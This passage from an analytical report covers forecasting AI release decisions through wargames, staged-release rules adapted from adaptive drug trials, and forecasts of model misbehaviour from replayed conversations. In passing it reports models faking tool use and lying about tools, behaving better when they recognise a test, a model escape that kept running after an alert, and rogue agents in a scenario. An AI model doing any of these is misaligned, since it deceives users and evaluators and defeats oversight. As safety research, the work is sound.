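Perla and Rubel are right about the usual wargame, which is long, played only once, and shaped at each turn by an umpire's rulings. In Green's games, each group faced a single decision, 10 to 22 groups tackled each conflict, and Green could compare their choices with what had happened. This evidence is good enough to let such a game influence a forecast, but it doesn't show that the share of groups choosing an option is the probability of that option. In a dispute between Dutch artists and their government,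 only 29% of the groups chose what the parties actually did, so most of the groups would have misled a forecaster.

### What AI games have found

In the game Intelligence Rising, players explore possible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. In these games, races to develop AI were destabilising, companies' interests were hard to align with national ones, and international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

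The finding about races is useful for release forecasts because real companies seldom admit that a rival made them hurry. An organiser could run some of the release games without the rival player to see how much a rival matters. But a pattern that facilitators noticed across many games is not a probability, so the forecaster would still have to have several groups play out the decision being forecast.

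RAND has run more games, though their players take the role of government. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, or roughly 13 people per two-hour run. In *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has since put its total in the hundreds. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players advise the US president after China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year and an American company claims to have it already. Over six runs, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to check such claims and better arrangements for dealing with AI companies.

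The Robot Insurgency exercise had four runs of 10 to 16 players each. In the first of two turns, players face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Players favoured very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also wanted a detailed plan written before any such crisis. Smith and colleagues are waiting to look for trends until they have enough runs of one scenario.

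This matters for release forecasts because a government can overrule a developer, as happened with Fable 5. A forecaster could use RAND's format to ask what officials would do about a dangerous model already on sale, and whether a mistaken first guess about an attack would lead them to restrict the wrong company. RAND has also published an exercise about biological risk, the subject the 2026 record covers least. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of outbreaks. These suggestions are useful for a government, but they don't give the probability that a developer would hold a model back.

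The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, runs a game in which different players represent a developer's leadership and its safety team. Others represent the US government, China, and the press and public. According to a listing for one session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the game starts in January 2028, when a leading US company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee, and proceeds month by month. More than 200 people have taken part, according to a description published by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Separating leaders from safety staff is worth copying, since disagreement between them could decide whether a model is released. An organiser studying a decision about next month's model would need to start the game much closer to the present.

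AI companies run their own games, but outsiders see little of them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is mainly political, especially how to educate members of Congress before they write new laws, so outsiders can learn little from it about what would make a company hold back a model. If a company does rehearse its release decisions, its staff will know much more about its likely response than any outside forecaster.

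### Language models as players

Eight groups of five players take up 40 people's time, but language models could play the same game a thousand times overnight. The extra runs are useful only if the models' choices vary in roughly the way people's do.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, which is one reason to doubt wargames played by language models. A game about whether to release a dangerous model looks a lot like an alignment test, so a model playing the chief executive may choose differently than it would in another setting.

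*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared models with people in a simple AI race. In each round, two companies choose between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize, but the more often it chose the unsafe option, the more likely it is to lose everything. The human players, from an earlier experiment, chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

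The human players and the models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by sequence and found eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

The models' choices also depended heavily on how the organisers described their characters, so an organiser could greatly change a wargame's result by rewriting the chief executive's personality. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead in races with three to five players, it chose the unsafe option in 6% of its decisions with a cautious character and 63% with a risk-loving one.

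Pham and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. Today's best models probably follow such a simple game much better, but an organiser should still check this before drawing conclusions from their moves.

These human players were not experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses crisis simulations designed for training people, and gives several models the same briefings and options as the human participants. This is a good design for a release game, because any difference in the choices then comes from the players. The closest comparison with experts is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which used a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive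 than national security experts, were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was presented, and did not properly account for differences between opponents.

*AI Arms and Influence* also describes an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in which each company's models had a recognisable style. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Newer models may behave differently, but the choice of which model plays the chief executive could still determine much of a wargame's result before the game starts.

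AI models can play a wargame many times with little effort, but the results don't show how often people would make the same choices. If one model restricted the release in 750 of 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would extend less than three percentage points either side of 75%. That would be a precise estimate of how often the model restricts the release, but a developer might be much more or less likely to do so. Models are more useful in rehearsals, where they can help an organiser find confusing instructions or collect unusual moves to put to human players.

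### From eight groups to a cautious range

Suppose a forecaster runs the invented game with eight groups of people. After the test flags the model, six groups restrict it to vetted organisations, one releases it to all subscribers with extra monitoring, and one sells access to a single government.

The forecaster should first look for responses missing from the tree of possible decisions. Here the sale to one government is missing, and it needs its own branch and its own estimate of the risk. A rough method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that another group would respond in a new way. It divides the number of responses that turned up exactly once by the number of groups. Two responses turned up once among the eight groups, so the chance is about 2 / 8 = 25%. The estimate is very uncertain with so few groups, but it suggests that the forecaster should run several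 more before treating the list as complete.

The next step is to focus on one decision. All the groups should face the same flagged test, with the same information and time to decide. Otherwise, a group that restricted the model because the umpire had just invented a leak would count the same as one that restricted it because of the test.

Six out of eight groups is 75%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 93%, and that interval assumes the groups are independent. If all 40 players come from the same AI safety meetings, they have probably read the same articles and share ideas about what a responsible company would do. The forecaster would learn less from a ninth group from that community than from a group of product managers.

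Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of groups. The effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of groups from one community and ρ measures how alike their decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, which is a guess, the eight groups are worth

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3

independent ones. The interval widens to between 27% and 96%, which excludes very little. Recruiting two groups from each of four communities, such as safety researchers, product managers, investors and former officials, would raise the effective number to 6.7. The interval would then be 38% to 94%.

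These methods don't account for the differences between a game and a real company. Players lose nothing if the invented developer runs out of money, and they can't know everything its managers know. The forecaster should therefore also test the game on decisions that developers have already made. For example, the forecaster could give new groups a disguised version of OpenAI's position after Astra's cyber tests in August 2026 and see how many would slow the release. Another test is whether anyone playing the regulator comes up with an order like the one that shut down Fable 5. The forecaster should exclude players who recognise the case, which will be a problem with such well-known events.

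A forecaster can also check the final number against the observed record, which gave a share of about two in three. That is probably too high. The games suggest 75%, but their players may be more cautious than real managers. A forecaster might reasonably settle on two in three, with a range from 40% to 90%. In the tree from the previous section, a share of two in three gives a 4.2% chance of a serious incident. The chance is 5.2% if the share is 40%, and 3.3% if it is 90%.

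The forecaster could have got the 4.2% from the record alone, so the eight games barely changed the forecast on this question. They were more useful for revealing the sale to a single government. For a bad result about biological weapons, where there is hardly any record, the forecast would depend more on the games and its range should be wider.

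## Setting the rules for moving between release stages

A forecaster has to guess much less if the developer has written down which results would lead it to widen a release and which would lead it to stop. In a staged release, the developer applies these rules at each stage gate, the decision point between one group of users and the next. Designers of adaptive trials have worked on the same problem for decades, because investigators who act on half a trial's data can easily mistake a chance result for a real effect.

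### What drug regulators ask for

E20, the draft guideline on adaptive trials that FDA published, asks investigators to state before the first patient joins how many interim analyses they will do and when, what they may change after each one, and which results they expect to trigger a change. It also asks them to keep the chance of a false positive within a stated limit, correct their estimates for the adaptations, and withhold interim results from people whose behaviour the results might affect.

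In one of the draft's examples, investigators change the size of a trial according to how well the drug seems to be working. If they then analyse the results as though they had fixed the size at the start, they can more than double the chance of a false positive.

Stopping a trial early for success also biases its estimates. Investigators tend to stop when the data happen to look unusually good, so the drug appears better than it is. Picking the best of several treatments has the same effect. Suppose a developer tries three sets of safeguards on equal groups of users, and each set lets through five incidents on average. The best-performing set will show only about 3.2 on average, so a developer that chooses it and forecasts from its record will expect too few incidents.

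The draft warns against adaptive designs where patients join quickly but outcomes take a long time to appear. Many AI releases are like this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, wider access was due within days, while an attacker might need months to prepare a serious attack. If early results are to influence the next stage, the developer has to keep each stage open long enough for harm to appear. Regulators likewise expect a minimum period of follow-up before investigators stop a trial early for success.

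E20 does not cover changes that depend entirely on information from outside the trial. The closest equivalent for a release is a government order like the one against Fable 5. A forecaster who knows a developer's stage gates still needs to estimate the probability of such events separately.

### Objections to the draft

E20 was still a draft in the summer of 2026. FDA lists its September 2025 version as "Not for implementation". Switzerland's drug regulator reported only one final guideline from ICH's June 2026 assembly, on good clinical practice (Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026)). In November ICH adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things", according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*. E20 may have been adopted then too, so its status is worth checking before relying on it.

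The European Medicines Agency received 22 comments on the draft. Most of the industry welcomed a common international standard, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026), but drug companies and their statisticians objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. The drug companies' federation, EFPIA, suggested that investigators might instead have to justify leaving out interim analyses, since without them they may learn only at the end that they should have stopped the trial long before (EMA, *Overview of comments received*, 2026). Similarly, an AI developer that releases a model to everyone at once could have to explain why it didn't do so in stages.

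Berry Consultants (2025), a firm of trial statisticians, objected that the draft refers 25 times to "anticipated" rules or the like, which suggests that investigators may treat them as flexible. The firm pointed out that nobody would call random assignment an "anticipated" feature of a trial. If investigators want the freedom to depart from a rule, they need more conservative statistics, and so may need more patients. The firm also thought the draft gave too much weight to the risk of approving useless drugs and too little to the risk of missing good ones. EFPIA's comments repeat several of these points almost word for word, so they are not independent support.

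The draft recommends that rules for giving up on a drug be non-binding. Investigators calculate the chance of a false positive as if they will never give up early, so they can then stop or continue without increasing that chance. In an AI release, passing the gate corresponds to declaring the drug effective, and halting corresponds to giving up on it. A developer can therefore halt for reasons it didn't foresee, but should strictly follow its rule for widening access.

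### How much a quiet stage can show

Suppose the invented developer's vetted organisations complete 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. An incident here is a session in which the model damages somebody's system, which is far more common than the $100 million attack in the forecast question. If the true rate is p per session and sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives such a run a 5% chance solves

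(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 10,000 sessions with no incidents put the upper 95% limit on the incident rate at about 3 per 10,000. If the developer then opens the model to the public for 10 million sessions, the test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 incidents.

To choose the size of a stage, the developer can work backwards. If the next stage will have N sessions and the developer will accept an average of at most T incidents in it, the current stage needs

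n = 3N / T

sessions without an incident. For 10 million sessions and a tolerance of 100 incidents, that is 300,000. For a tolerance of 10, it is 3 million.

The same formula limits how fast a release can grow. After a stage with no incidents, the next stage can be up to T/3 times as large, where T is the number of incidents the developer will tolerate in that next stage. A developer that tolerates 30 incidents can expand tenfold. With a tolerance of three, the next stage can be no larger than the last one, and with a tolerance of one, it can be at most a third the size. Counting all the sessions so far helps a little, provided the early ones still apply to the current version. But for harms so serious that even one would be too many, a count of incident-free sessions can't justify a wider release.

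A developer might prefer a rule that allows a few incidents. The table gives the stage sizes for a tolerance of 100 incidents in 10 million sessions.

| Incidents allowed in the stage | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

The developer has to choose one row in advance. Suppose it plans for 300,000 sessions, sees an incident, extends the stage to 474,000, and keeps moving down the table each time the model fails. A model with exactly the highest tolerable incident rate would then have about an 11% chance of passing at some row, although its chance on any single row is only 5%.

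### Why repeated looks mislead

The same thing happens when a developer compares two models. Suppose a new model causes harm exactly as often as the old one. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. If the developer tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. It would be 23% for five separate experiments, but here each test reuses the earlier data. Testing after each tenth raises it to about 19%, and a developer that keeps testing indefinitely as data comes in is certain to find a difference eventually.

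The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold every time. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls with each look. The table shows how many standard errors from zero the difference has to be, for five evenly spaced looks and a total false-positive chance of 5%.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
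|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires one below about 0.000005 at the first look but 0.041 at the last, so investigators who never stop early lose very little statistical power.

Both rules assume that investigators know how many looks they will take and space them evenly. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed these assumptions with a method called alpha spending, where alpha is the total chance of a false positive. Investigators decide in advance how much of the 5% they will have used by the time any given share of the data is in. Halfway through, a spending curve resembling O'Brien and Fleming's rule has used about 0.6 percentage points, and one resembling Pocock's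 has used 3.1. If the monitoring committee can't meet until 45% of the data are in, instead of the planned 40%, the statisticians read the allowance for 45% off the curve and calculate the threshold from it.

The method fails if the investigators schedule an analysis because the results so far seem interesting. An AI developer is very likely to do this, because its staff will call a meeting as soon as they see something alarming.

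### Making it easier to stop than to expand

These thresholds guard against announcing an effect that isn't real, but for a developer watching for harm, missing a real one is worse. Suppose the developer expects one incident by the first look at the highest rate it will tolerate. If it applied O'Brien and Fleming's threshold to the count, it would have to see nine incidents before stopping the release, and even Pocock's would require five.

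Stopping and expanding therefore need different thresholds. O'Brien and Fleming's rule is a sensible template for expansion, because a developer should need overwhelming evidence to declare a model safe after a fifth of the planned sessions. For stopping, a developer might accept a 20% or higher chance of a false alarm, because a false alarm costs some weeks of sales and the developer can restart the release after an investigation.

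### Methods that allow a look at any time

Newer methods let a developer check the data after every session and stop at any time. In effect, the developer bets against a hypothesis, starting with an imaginary $1, at odds that give it no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The amount it holds at any moment is called an e-value. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So a developer that rejects the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, however often it checks the data.

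Suppose the hypothesis is that the model causes at least 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the developer bets as if the true rate were 1 per 10,000. Each quiet session multiplies its money by

(1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0003) ≈ 1.0002,

and each incident divides it by three. Without any incidents, it takes about 15,000 sessions to reach $20, compared with 10,000 under a plan with a single look at a fixed time. Every incident adds about 5,500 sessions.

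To watch for harm, the developer can also run the opposite bet, against the hypothesis that the incident rate is at most 1 per 10,000 sessions. Each incident triples the money in this bet, and each quiet session shrinks it by 0.02%. The developer can set a higher target for expanding the release than for halting it. If it expands only when the first bet reaches $100, which takes about 23,000 quiet sessions, it has at most a 1% chance of expanding the release of a model with the intolerable rate. If it halts when the second bet reaches $5, it has at most a 20% chance of a false alarm. Two incidents within the first 2,900 sessions would halt the release, as would three within the first 8,400.

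A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. After every session, the developer updates a range for the true rate, and there is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain that rate. With the first bet above, the upper limit after 10,000 sessions without an incident is 4 incidents per 10,000, instead of the 3 given by the rule of three. That seems a small increase for a developer that can't promise not to check the results early.

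### Trying out a rule before using it

A developer can test how well a rule works by simulating thousands of releases and applying the rule to each. The FDA draft calls for such simulations when they are critical to understanding a trial design. Investigators have to test the design under the full range of plausible assumptions and compare it with a simpler design whose behaviour they already understand.

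Take a stage of 50,000 sessions. A safe model causes 1 incident per 100,000 sessions and a dangerous one causes 1 per 10,000, so the developer expects 0.5 incidents from the first and 5 from the second. The table shows the shares that a large simulation would settle on. (For rules as simple as these, it is also possible to calculate them directly.)

| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models passed | Dangerous models passed if half of incidents go unnoticed |
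|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first incident | 39% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Stop at the second | 9% | 4% | 29% |
| Stop at the third | 1.4% | 12% | 54% |

The choice between these rules depends on how much worse it is to pass a dangerous model than to stop a safe one. If a fifth of models are dangerous, as in the tree, and the developer notices every incident, stopping at the second incident is best when passing a dangerous model is about 4 to 36 times as bad. Above 36, stopping at the first incident is best. The second-incident rule also limits exposure, because a dangerous model runs for about 19,500 sessions on average instead of 50,000.

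The last column shows why simulations need pessimistic scenarios as well as the expected one. Under the second-incident rule, missing half the incidents makes a dangerous model seven times as likely to pass. Another scenario to try is clustered incidents. Suppose the dangerous model attracts an average of one attacker during the stage and each attacker causes five incidents, so the expected total is still five. In 37% of releases, no attacker appears during the stage and the model passes under any of the three rules.

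Developers can simulate evaluations in the same way. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030 to see when they would detect that AI systems could do tasks that take a person about two weeks. When money was short, the simulated evaluators dropped the hardest and most expensive tasks. The usual score, which adds up the tasks solved and gives more weight to hard ones, then detected this ability late or not at all. A method that estimated how success falls as tasks get longer still detected it on time, because it could extrapolate from the easier tasks. Bova assumed that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every seven months. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, so a late warning would now matter more.

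A simulation covers only what its designers thought of. EFPIA asked whether investigators could simply acknowledge that unexpected safety problems may arise and adjust if they do, since nobody can simulate such problems at the planning stage (EMA). This seems reasonable for AI releases as long as the adjustment makes the rule more cautious.

### Who should see the results

Even a good rule can fail if the wrong people see the results while a stage is running. The FDA draft gives the example of investigators and patients who learn halfway through a trial that a drug looks disappointing. They may conclude that it doesn't work, and fewer patients may then join the trial or keep taking the drug. A change to the trial can also reveal the results, since anyone who knows the rule can work backwards from the new sample size. Investigators can limit this by allowing only a few possible sizes or by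 keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document.

In an AI release, the staff who classify incidents are the people to worry about most. If a second incident will stop the release, a reviewer who knows about the first has a reason to call the next borderline case minor. Reviewers should therefore work without knowing the running total. Forecasters benefit when the developer publishes the evidence behind a decision before making it, and the developer can still do this by keeping the total confidential during a stage and publishing it at the gate.

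In drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. Its members have no conflicts of interest and no other part in the trial, and at least one is a statistician experienced in this work. A separate group of statisticians prepares the committee's reports. The committee follows a written charter and sends its recommendations to people at the company who are not running the trial. The company can usually carry out the recommendations without seeing the results. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may share the main findings so that the company can decide.

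OpenAI has an internal group that recommends safeguards to its leaders, and METR has close access to Anthropic's models, but neither arrangement gives an independent body the interim results of a staged release. An equivalent committee would need incident reports and usage data straight from the developer's systems, because a summary written by the product team would not be independent. Its members would need expertise relevant to the possible harms, such as in hacking or biology, and should hold no shares in the company. The committee would also have to act much faster than a medical one. In OpenAI's September escape, the model kept running for hours after someone acknowledged the alert. One member would therefore have to be on call at all times, with the power to order a temporary halt.

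People in medicine disagree about how much discretion the committee should have. Under the draft, the committee recommends adaptations, using the planned rule as a guide. Berry Consultants would have it check that following the rule is still safe, and recommend a departure only when patients' safety or the trial's integrity requires one. Combining the two approaches would work well for AI releases. The committee could recommend a halt for any good reason, but could approve expansion only if the results met the written conditions.

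### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

**Early users are not a random sample**, because developers choose them for being careful and trustworthy. If vetting keeps out every capable attacker, even 10 million sessions without an incident provide no evidence about what such attackers would do with the model. The rule of three therefore limits the incident rate only for users like those in the stage. Serious incidents are better evidence about a wider release, because a model that causes them among vetted organisations will probably do at least as badly among the public. A developer can therefore stop a release with some confidence based on first-stage results, but needs other evidence, such as the results of attacks by hired testers, to widen it.

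**Developers rarely have a control group.** Trial investigators compare patients on a drug with similar patients who are not taking it. A developer usually has only last month's figures for comparison, and incidents may have risen since then because attackers everywhere have become more active. The FDA draft raises a similar concern about trials that assign more new patients to the treatment that seems to be working, since patients who join later may differ from those who joined earlier. The developer can create a control group by keeping a randomly chosen share of eligible customers on the old model while the others use the new one. Like a lottery for early access, this helps measure problems among customers but not attacks on outsiders. For attacks, the developer has to set its limit on the number of incidents rather than on a difference between groups.

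Unlike tumours in a clinical trial, attackers learn from one another how to get round safeguards. A model can go through a million sessions without incident and then have a hundred incidents in the week after somebody publishes a jailbreak. The bet used to detect harm still works, because its false-alarm limit holds even when the incident rate varies, as long as the rate never exceeds the tolerated level. But a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety once a jailbreak is public, so the developer should restart the count at that point. The developer should also continue monitoring after the last stage, when a trial would have ended.

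**A small first stage reveals little about the risk of rare catastrophes.** In the tree, a dangerous model on general release has a 30% chance of a serious incident within six months. Suppose the first stage gives 5% of users access for one month, and the risk is proportional to users and time. A dangerous model then has only a 0.3% chance of causing a serious incident during that stage. A month without one lowers the forecaster's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 19.95%. Interim counts of these incidents are therefore almost useless, and so is any stopping boundary that depends on them. A developer can still write down in advance which test results will stop the release, and count events that might come before a catastrophe, such as attempted attacks that the safeguards barely caught.

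**Developers see interim data.** A drug company can go without its interim data for years, but a developer that hosts a model has to watch its use to block abuse. Some drug trials have a milder version of this problem because doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment. Even then, the draft strongly recommends withholding each group's totals from doctors, patients and the company. A developer could do much the same by letting its security team handle individual incidents while only the committee sees the total and how close it is to the limit. Some staff will probably work out the total anyway, so methods that stay valid however often people look at the data suit AI releases better than a fixed schedule of looks. A record of who saw which figures would also help outsiders judge the decision later.

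## Judging whether earlier test results still apply

Suppose the hypothetical developer responds to the poor May test results by adding safeguards and giving the model only to vetted organisations. People will read the evaluator's report on the May model as if it described the June release. Someone has to work out which findings still apply to that release before anyone relies on the report at a stage gate.

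### What each kind of change does to a finding

| Change | Carries over | Needs a partial retest | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The test tasks and the list of dangers to look for | Dangerous abilities, on a sample of the earlier tasks | Refusal rates, misbehaviour rates, and any finding that the model can't do something |
| New safeguards | What the model can do with safeguards off | Attacks that worked before, plus some designed for the new safeguards | The share of attacks that got through |
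| Different users | How the model answers a given request | Requests typical of the new group | Incident rates from the old group |
| More tools | Any finding that the model can do something dangerous | Tasks on which the new tools might help | Any finding that the model can't do something |
| Larger scale | Incident rates per session, if the users are similar | Borderline failures, with many tries at each | "We saw no incidents", as a claim about the total |

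Findings that a model can do something dangerous generally stay valid longer than findings that it can't. If the May model broke into a test network using only a command line, it can still do so after the developer adds a web browser. But if it failed, adding the browser may let it succeed.

The hypothetical developer makes two changes at once. The evidence that the model is dangerous with its safeguards off still applies after both. The evaluator has to run new attacks against the new safeguards, and the count of incidents among vetted organisations starts from zero.

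### Combining results from before and after a change

Retesting is expensive, so evaluators will want to reuse the old data where possible. When an adaptive trial changes midway, the standard procedure is to analyse the data from before and after the change separately, check whether the two sets of results differ, and combine them by a rule fixed before the trial began.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that fewer than 5% of attacks get past the safeguards. Hired attackers make 200 attempts in May, and 5 succeed. The developer then updates the safeguards, and in a second round of 200 attempts, 6 succeed. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing this few successes or fewer would be 6.2% in the first round and 12.4% in the second, so neither round is convincing alone.

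Finding no statistically significant difference between two small samples is weak evidence that the underlying rates are the same. Here the success rates were 2.5% and 3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.7, so the update could have made the safeguards considerably worse without the evaluator noticing.

To combine the rounds, the evaluator converts each of those chances into a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the result beats the 5% rate. The formula is

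Z = √w × z₁ + √(1 − w) × z₂,

where w is the weight of the first round. With a weight of one half, this gives

√0.5 × 1.535 + √0.5 × 1.156 ≈ 1.90,

which corresponds to a chance of just under 3%. The evaluator may use the May results to decide how large to make the second round, or which attackers to hire, and the chance of a false positive will still be at most 5%. But the weight has to stay where it was. Somebody who looks at both rounds and then reports only the better one has nearly a 10% chance of a false positive.

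The combined result is evidence only that at least one version lets through less than 5% of attacks. That could be because the old safeguards were excellent, even if the new ones are mediocre. This ambiguity matters less in most trials, where the drug usually stays the same while investigators change the number of patients or drop another dose. An evaluator should combine rounds only if there is good reason to think the change doesn't affect what the test measures, as with an update to the billing system. For new safeguards, it is better to run a larger second round. Suppose it found 12 successes in 400 attempts, which is still 3%. If the new safeguards really let through 5% of attacks, the chance of a result that low would be 3.6%, without using the May data.

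### Replaying old conversations with a new model

New weights are the most common change, because developers replace their models every few months. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how a new model would behave by giving it the old model's conversations. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted instances of known kinds. After the release, the researchers counted misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations the same way and compared the rates.

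The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. Here are some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
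| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts for the GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and across three releases the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

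Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with two methods that take less work. The first was OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content such as hate or harassment. For the 13 content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. The second was to assume that nothing had changed since the previous model, as an evaluator does when letting an old result stand. The simulation did better than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

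Old misbehaviour rates are surprisingly hard to improve on as forecasts. For the nine behaviours whose rate changed little between the two models, the old rate was usually the better forecast. For the other eleven, the simulation was more accurate in eight cases. Forecasters can't know in advance which group a behaviour belongs to, even when the simulation predicts a large change. It predicted that fabricated facts would occur at less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but they became more common.

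One possible correction is to run the old model through the simulation too. When Williams and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 produced harassment 37.6 times per 100,000 simulated replies, well below its real rate of 56, so the simulation seems to have missed some. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast to match gives 54, much closer to the real 63. But the correction helps with only four of the nine kinds of disallowed content the paper reports this way, and for the other five it makes the forecast worse or makes little difference.

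Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the real rates. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them weakened the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts, and they say that this comparison should no longer count as confirmatory.

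Another advantage of the replayed conversations was that they didn't look like tests. A copy of GPT-5.2, asked to identify evaluations, flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it, in which case the result does not apply to real use, even if the developer changes nothing.

### When the users or the product change

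A replay reflects the people whose conversations it uses, and old conversations contain no requests for a tool that did not yet exist. Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, new tools, world events or the season can all change what people ask. They also warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

This method is poorly suited to the hypothetical developer's decision to limit release to vetted organisations. The study excluded business accounts, software built by outside developers, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, and such organisations probably do most of their work in these ways. The developer would do better to replay the organisations' own earlier conversations, if their contracts allow it.

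An experiment with public data gives some idea of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are based on conversations from a different group of users. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to much weaker models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. The loss of accuracy is smaller than two years of change might suggest, and the result means outsiders can make rough forecasts without a developer's private data. But both sets consist of people chatting, so the experiment provides little evidence about a move from chat to agents that act on their own.

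For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated ChatGPT and the real one, particularly when the model used tools, rather than from differences between the two models' users. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team has since tried having another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When that model could consult resources such as the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This shows that the simulation is convincing, but not whether forecasts made with it are accurate.

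### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Replaying a million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in ten million. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of such failures, but it counts all sessions without a failure equally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

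A model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, meaning that one reply in 1,000 has the harmful content. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law,

−log q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that the developer estimates from the ten riskiest requests in its test.

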